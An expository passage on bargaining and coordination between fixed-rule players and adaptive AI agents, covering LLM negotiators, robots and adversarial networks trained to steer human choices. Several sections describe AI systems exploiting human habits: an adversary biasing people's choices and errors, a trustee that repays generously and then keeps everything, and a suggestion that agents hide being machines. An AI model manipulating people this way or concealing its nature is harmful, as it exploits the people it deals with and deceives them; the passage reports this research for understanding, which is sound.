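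The Bayesian agents are also firm only when they propose. When they respond, they accept any trade that leaves them slightly better off. Suppose such an agent values blue chips at 90 cents, a person values them at 20 cents and knows the agent's value, and both value green chips at 50 cents. If she offers 5 blue chips for 5 green ones, she gains $1.50 and the agent gains $2.00. If she asks for 8 green chips instead, she gains $3.00, and the agent still accepts because it gains 50 cents. An opponent who understood the rule could therefore take most of the gain by making the offers herself.

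The agents' own offers might do worse against people. The agents assume that others, like themselves, will accept any profitable trade, but many people refuse an unequal split even when refusing costs them money. The people in this experiment seem to have expected such refusals from each other, because they mostly proposed even exchanges although they were anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect.

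GPT-4o made large concessions to reach agreement. Some of the language models' proposals offered as many as five chips for one, and some would have lost the proposer money. GPT-4o also agreed to trades early and then lacked the chips for better ones. Qian and colleagues suspect that training on cooperative conversations rewards models for avoiding friction, though they can't separate this from other possible causes. Asking the models to draft several proposals and choose among them didn't substantially improve the results.

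As with the Bayesian agents, this generosity did little harm among players of the same kind, since what one copy of GPT-4o gave away, another received. It would do more harm against an opponent who had noticed it. Qian and colleagues predict that people who recognize that they are negotiating with a conceding model may reasonably become more aggressive. They also worry that frequent dealings with agents that bargain hard might weaken people's own habits of fairness. The experiment tested neither prediction, because no person in it bargained with a machine.

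Both models date from 2024, and newer generations have long replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. To test a current model, researchers would need to have people play against it repeatedly and see whether their offers get harsher.

The person who deploys a model can also change its tendency with a few sentences of instructions. Qian and colleagues describe an experimental marketplace, set up by Imas and others, where people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated on their behalf. The results varied more than when the people negotiated themselves, so an opponent who knows only which model she faces can't fully predict how it will negotiate. Like the automaton player, who chooses the machine, the owner who writes the instructions can replace a yielding default with a firmer strategy. Owners who keep the default are committed to a strategy they didn't choose,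 and everyone who has used the same model can learn it.

### Publishing the rule

Designers have some control over how much people know about an agent. Publishing its rule helps if people think the agent is softer than it really is, and hurts if they think it is firmer.

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers who ask for 20 dollars off. Asking takes time and trouble that a customer values at 2 dollars, so it's worth trying if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. One version of the agent agrees 2 per cent of the time, but customers guess 25 per cent and all of them ask. If the shop publishes the true figure, they stop asking, which saves the shop an average of 40 cents per customer in discounts and saves the customers their trouble. Another version agrees 60 per cent of the time, but customers guess 5 per cent and nobody asks. If the shop publishes that figure, everybody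 asks and the shop loses an average of 12 dollars per customer.

Real rules also have exceptions, and these are harder to publish safely. If a shop refuses refunds without a receipt, except for gifts, many customers will falsely claim that their items were gifts. Removing the exception makes the rule firm again, but people who really did receive gifts can then no longer get refunds without a receipt.

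Operators of self-driving cars face this problem even if they never publish a rule for crossings. They have to convince passengers and regulators that their cars almost never hit anybody, and pedestrians can learn from the same safety figures how little they risk by stepping out. Karpus and colleagues argue more generally that people may find it easier to decide to exploit AI if companies and legislators announce that it will be benevolent by default.

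One response is to hide that the agent is a machine, though a driverless car can't do this. Karpus and colleagues cite experiments on repeated games in which programs could get people to cooperate as long as the people thought they might be playing another person. Cooperation collapsed once they knew they were playing a program. Karpus and colleagues also warn that people who can't tell whether they are dealing with a machine might start to treat other people the way they treat machines.

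Another response is to keep the yielding rule and penalize pedestrians in some other way. Fox and colleagues half-seriously suggest fitting cars with small water pistols, so that an assertive pedestrian gets wet instead of being hit. They also propose that future models include the cost of being recorded and fined. In the crossing game, stepping out gains the pedestrian 1, so a fine of 25 would deter her if she expected to pay it more than once in 25 times. The car could then follow a public rule of braking for everybody. However, every passing taxi would be collecting evidence against people on foot, and a city that shares Millard-Ball's hopes for pedestrian streets might prefer to let them cross.

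## Inflexible people facing AI agents that adapt

Pedestrians adapt to a robotaxi's fixed rule. The roles reverse when an AI agent works out the best reply to a person's fixed habit or an institution's fixed rule. The person or institution is then the automaton player and the AI is the optimizer. In theory, the optimizer can push a fixed player down to its security level in a game of pure conflict. Where both sides can gain by cooperating, a fixed player with a well-chosen rule can take most of the gain, but few people chose their habits with an optimizer in mind.

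### AI trained against a model of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built an optimizer of this kind. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from everything that had happened so far. They then froze this model and trained a second network, the adversary, to steer it towards a chosen goal. Training the adversary on real people would have taken far too long, so it interacted with them only after training.

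| Task | People used for the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | People chose the adversary's target 70% of the time, against 50% with no bias |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing with a trustee | 232 | 209 and 155 | A trustee trained to earn the most earned more than one trained to be fair, which left a smaller gap between the players |

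In the first task, a person chooses 100 times between two squares and earns a cent whenever the chosen square hides a reward. The adversary places the rewards before each choice and has to put exactly 25 on each square over the game. In simulations, it put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was almost certain to choose the target.

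In the second task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common shape but not for the rare one, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary chose only the order, and it put more of the rare shapes near the end, where people made more mistakes. It had no information about how the particular person was responding, so it exploited a weakness that people share.

This task is the closest of the three to pure conflict, because the adversary gained from the errors that people were trying to avoid. Even so, the zero-sum theorem explains little of the result. A person who always followed the instructions would make no errors, whatever the order, so the security level is zero errors, which a suitable machine would achieve. People made 9.5 errors even without an adversary, because they couldn't follow the instructions perfectly. The adversary added about two more. People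 earned no extra money for accuracy, so they might have done better with something at stake.

In the task with the squares, the adversary's reward didn't depend on what people earned. Someone who picked the same square every time would collect exactly 25 cents, and the adversary would fail completely if that square wasn't its target. The people it steered were flexible in their choices and moved towards whichever square had paid off, but their way of learning stayed fixed. That made them easy to lead, like the buyer who learns from a supplier's deliveries.

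Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, measured what this costs people. Their hand-written program for the same task won an international competition to bias people's choices. It paid out on the target square in a regular, slowly stretching pattern, and broke off the pattern whenever the person tried the other square. People chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, about as often as with the trained adversary. Those who made 40 to 60 per cent of their choices on each square earned 28 cents on average. The rest averaged 24.6 cents, slightly less than they would have earned for certain by never switching.

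An adversary also needs a model that fits its opponent. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary against people's recorded behaviour and another against a standard learning algorithm. In simulations, opponents of the kind an adversary had trained on chose its target more than 70 per cent of the time, while the other kind chose it only 55 to 58 per cent of the time. A person with unusual habits may therefore be fairly safe until the AI has had time to learn them. But a model of typical habits can be simple. The networks that Dezfouli and colleagues used to predict people had only 10, 8 and 3 memory cells. Each cell holds a continuous number, so these aren't counts of an automaton's states. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used four cells and found that a person's ordinary pattern of choices predicted how far an adversary could shift those choices.

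Adapting also makes a computer harder to exploit. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior* reports that people who played against three kinds of computer defence found the adaptive one hardest to learn against, followed by the randomized one.

### Investing with a trustee that learns

In each of the ten rounds of Dezfouli and colleagues' third task, a person receives 20 units and decides how many to pass to the trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenters triple whatever the person passes on, which creates a surplus to share, and the trustee returns one of five shares, from nothing to everything. The trustee trained to earn the most began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It had learned to use the tendency of typical people to invest more after a good repayment.

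A firm investor could in theory do far better. Suppose a person makes a binding promise to the trustee to invest all 20 units every round as long as the trustee has always returned at least three-quarters, and otherwise to invest nothing for the rest of the game. If the trustee complies until the last round and then keeps everything, it earns 15 units nine times and 60 once, or 195 in total. Keeping everything in an earlier round would earn it at most 180. The person ends up with 405 units, about twice the 200 they would have had by never investing.

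The experiment did not test this argument, because nobody in it played by such a rule. If the person had followed the rule without announcing it, the trustee would have taken them for an ordinary generous investor. It would have found out about the threat only by triggering it, and both would have lost most of the gain. A firm person therefore needs an AI that responds to their own rule rather than to the average person.

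### Agents that accommodate their partners

Researchers have also trained AI agents to work with people, often aiming for agents that adapt to a stubborn partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup, and both get the same score for every dish, so they only have to settle how to split the work and whose plan to follow.

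The usual training method was self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Carroll and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate people, using about 16 recorded games for each kitchen, and then trained an agent to do as well as possible alongside that model. The agent's strategy is therefore close to a best response to a fixed human strategy. They then had 60 people each play in five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than the agents that had trained only with other agents, and in the other two it scored about as high as the best of them.

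In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained on human play tended to carry onions in whichever direction the person was going, but it kept to the shorter path when fetching soup. Carroll and colleagues report these as impressions and did not measure how often each side gave way.

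Later work deals with partners who have firmer preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who only picks up tomatoes. An agent that ignores this adds onions, and the mixed soup is worth nothing. An agent that follows the cook's preference makes tomato soup. The stubborn cook gets the soup she wants because the agent adjusts to keep them both from scoring nothing. People aren't always this rigid. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which tested four agents with 25 people, notes that people also adapt to their partners, which makes them hard to simulate.

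Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tried to measure stubbornness during the task. A person used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles, and the researchers always made the other bottle the better choice. Their robot assumed that people react only to their latest interactions with it, and estimated the chance that the person would switch to its goal. The robot earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the person's, and lost 0.32 points for each step in which the two visibly disagreed. If the person seemed likely to insist for four steps, the robot would lose 1.28 points by disagreeing in order to gain 1, so it did better by giving in. The table compares this robot with two others, in an experiment with 51 people who each did the task three times.

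| Robot | Which bottle | Trust in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the better bottle | The robot's choice every time | Lowest |
| Estimates stubbornness | 9 of 16 people had switched to the robot's choice by the third attempt | High |
| Always helps with the person's choice | 15 of 17 people kept their own choice every time | Highest, but not clearly above the robot that estimates stubbornness |

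The people who held firm with the middle robot got the bottle they wanted, but only because the designers had chosen to penalize disagreement. Only the robot's movements affected the arm, and Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for the task alone would have ignored the joystick. When a person and a robot carry a table together, however, the person can stop the work by refusing to move, so the robot has to take stubbornness into account whatever its designers intended.

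*Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) studies this carrying task. Its robot measures how stubborn the person has become, based on their accumulated discomfort from following it. Above a threshold, the robot stops leading and follows. The measure never falls, so a person who reaches the threshold keeps the lead for good. The rule implies that someone who understood it could get the lead early by acting uncomfortable, though it is only an inference that people would do so.

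### Bargaining between models of unequal strength

In theory, a firm person would have an advantage in negotiating with a clever AI that maximizes its owner's profit, for the same reason that Schelling's buyer got the house cheaply. But in the closest experiments, where AI models bargain with each other, the stronger model generally gets more.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) had models buy and sell, and gave each one only its own value for the item. The table shows the percentage of the surplus each buyer got from each seller. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the strongest.

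| Buyer | Seller: o3 | Seller: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seller: GPT-4.1 | Seller: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8 | 36.6 | 49.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 | 23.4 | 38.9 | 47.1 |

As a buyer, o3 got between 10 and 17 percentage points more than GPT-4.1 from every seller. This doesn't contradict Gilboa and Samet, because though GPT-4.1 was the weaker player, it wasn't committed to a rule.

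Stronger models also did better with real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four parallel markets, each person was randomly assigned either Opus 4.5 or the smaller, weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People rated the deals as equally fair with either model, so those with the weaker model don't seem to have noticed their disadvantage. The participants were volunteers from a single company, and Anthropic was testing its own products.

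Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices those participants had set. After Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the instruction had no significant effect on sales or prices. This is weak evidence against firmness as a strategy, because an agent told to be tough can still concede. A limit that the agent can't cross would be closer to the automaton player's commitment.

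The weaker model doesn't always lose. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), the older GPT-3.5 gave away almost everything as a seller, with an advantage of less than 1 compared with 19 to 20 for GPT-4o, but it had an advantage of 26 to 28 as a buyer. Prompts also matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives buyers and sellers different instructions, and cautions that the resulting shares describe behaviour under those instructions and may not reflect a bias in the model.

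A language model may also not optimize at all. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models negotiated a price with either good or poor alternatives to a deal, and largely ignored the difference. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models generally conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak. A person who holds firm against such a model might get a bargain when the model should hold out, or no deal when it should give in. Neither these experiments nor the trading game of Qian and colleagues put a person who held firm opposite an AI, so they don't show how often either outcome would occur.

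### How the AI side could remove the advantage

An AI that commits first becomes the leader, and the person has to adapt. Experiments have measured this, at least for cooperative tasks. The robot that always headed for its own bottle got it every time, and people trusted it less. People had to go round the Overcooked agents that did not change direction. In a market, the AI's owner may eventually lose customers because of lower trust, which limits how far the AI can push people.

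An AI that is firmer than people expect could gain by publishing its decision rule, and one that is softer could lose, as with the shop's discounts. Publishing a threshold like the carrying robot's would encourage everybody to reach it. This reasoning comes from the theory of commitment and depends on people reading and believing the rule.

An AI that acts for many clients also has a reputation to protect. Suppose it splits a surplus of 100 evenly in each deal, and one buyer refuses to accept less than 80. Agreeing earns the AI 20 instead of nothing. But if other buyers hear of it, each one who copies the demand costs the AI 30 by cutting its share from 50 to 20. It should agree only if it expects, on average, fewer than two imitators for every three concessions. The reputation models described earlier support this reasoning, but they don't measure how AI agents behave. The clients' interests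 may also conflict, because the client in today's deal would rather have 20 than nothing and may not want an agent that gives up her sale to protect other clients' profits.

Firm people are at a disadvantage in brief meetings because the AI can't tell which people are firm. Suppose an AI can make one final offer to divide a surplus of 100. Ordinary people accept 20 or more, but firm people accept nothing below 60. Offering 20 earns the AI 80 from each ordinary person and nothing from firm people, while offering 60 earns it 40 from everybody. The AI offers 60 only if more than half of the people it meets are firm. Below that share, firm people get no deal, although each would get 60 if the AI could recognize them.

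How long recognition takes depends on what the AI has to learn. The robot arm had to distinguish only two goals and five levels of stubbornness, and it could do so within a single attempt. A complicated personal rule would take longer. However, short meetings don't protect people from exploitation. The adversary that rearranged the shapes learned nothing about the individuals it faced, and those people still made more errors.

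### Laws and standing rules

A law can solve the problem of recognition by making everybody firm. If it forbids any deal that gives the buyer less than 60, the AI in the last example will offer every buyer 60 and keep 40. The AI doesn't have to learn anything about the buyer, and ordinary people benefit as much as stubborn ones. This works only if somebody enforces the law and the AI still profits from the deal, so a minimum above 100 would end all deals.

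Organisations can bind themselves in the same way. Suppose a city office needs a service that is worth 160 to it and costs the supplier 100 to provide. The office's rules forbid paying more than 110, and its staff can't raise the limit. An AI bargaining for the supplier can't get a higher price by persuading the staff, so its best option is to accept 110. The office then gets 50 of the surplus of 60. But if the supplier's cost rises to 115, the rule prevents a sale that would have created a surplus of 45.

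Most existing rules weren't written as bargaining positions, and many work only because people don't exploit them fully. Suppose a railway pays any delay claim of up to $20 without checking it, because a check costs $25. If it sells 10,000 tickets a month and 200 passengers claim $15 each, it pays out $3,000. If every passenger had an AI agent whose only goal was to maximize the refund, the agents could claim $20 for every ticket, and the railway would pay $200,000 under the same rule.

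The railway could respond by checking one claim in ten at random and charging $200 for a false one. A false claim would then lose $2 on average, since it would gain $20 nine times in ten and lose $200 one time in ten. The checks would add an average of $2.50 to the cost of each claim. The policy would still be a fixed rule, but because the checks are random, even an AI that knew the rule perfectly couldn't tell which claims would be checked. These examples are arguments about incentives and use invented numbers, but they suggest that an institution should test its rules against an AI's best reply before relying on their inflexibility, as the automaton player does when it chooses its machine.
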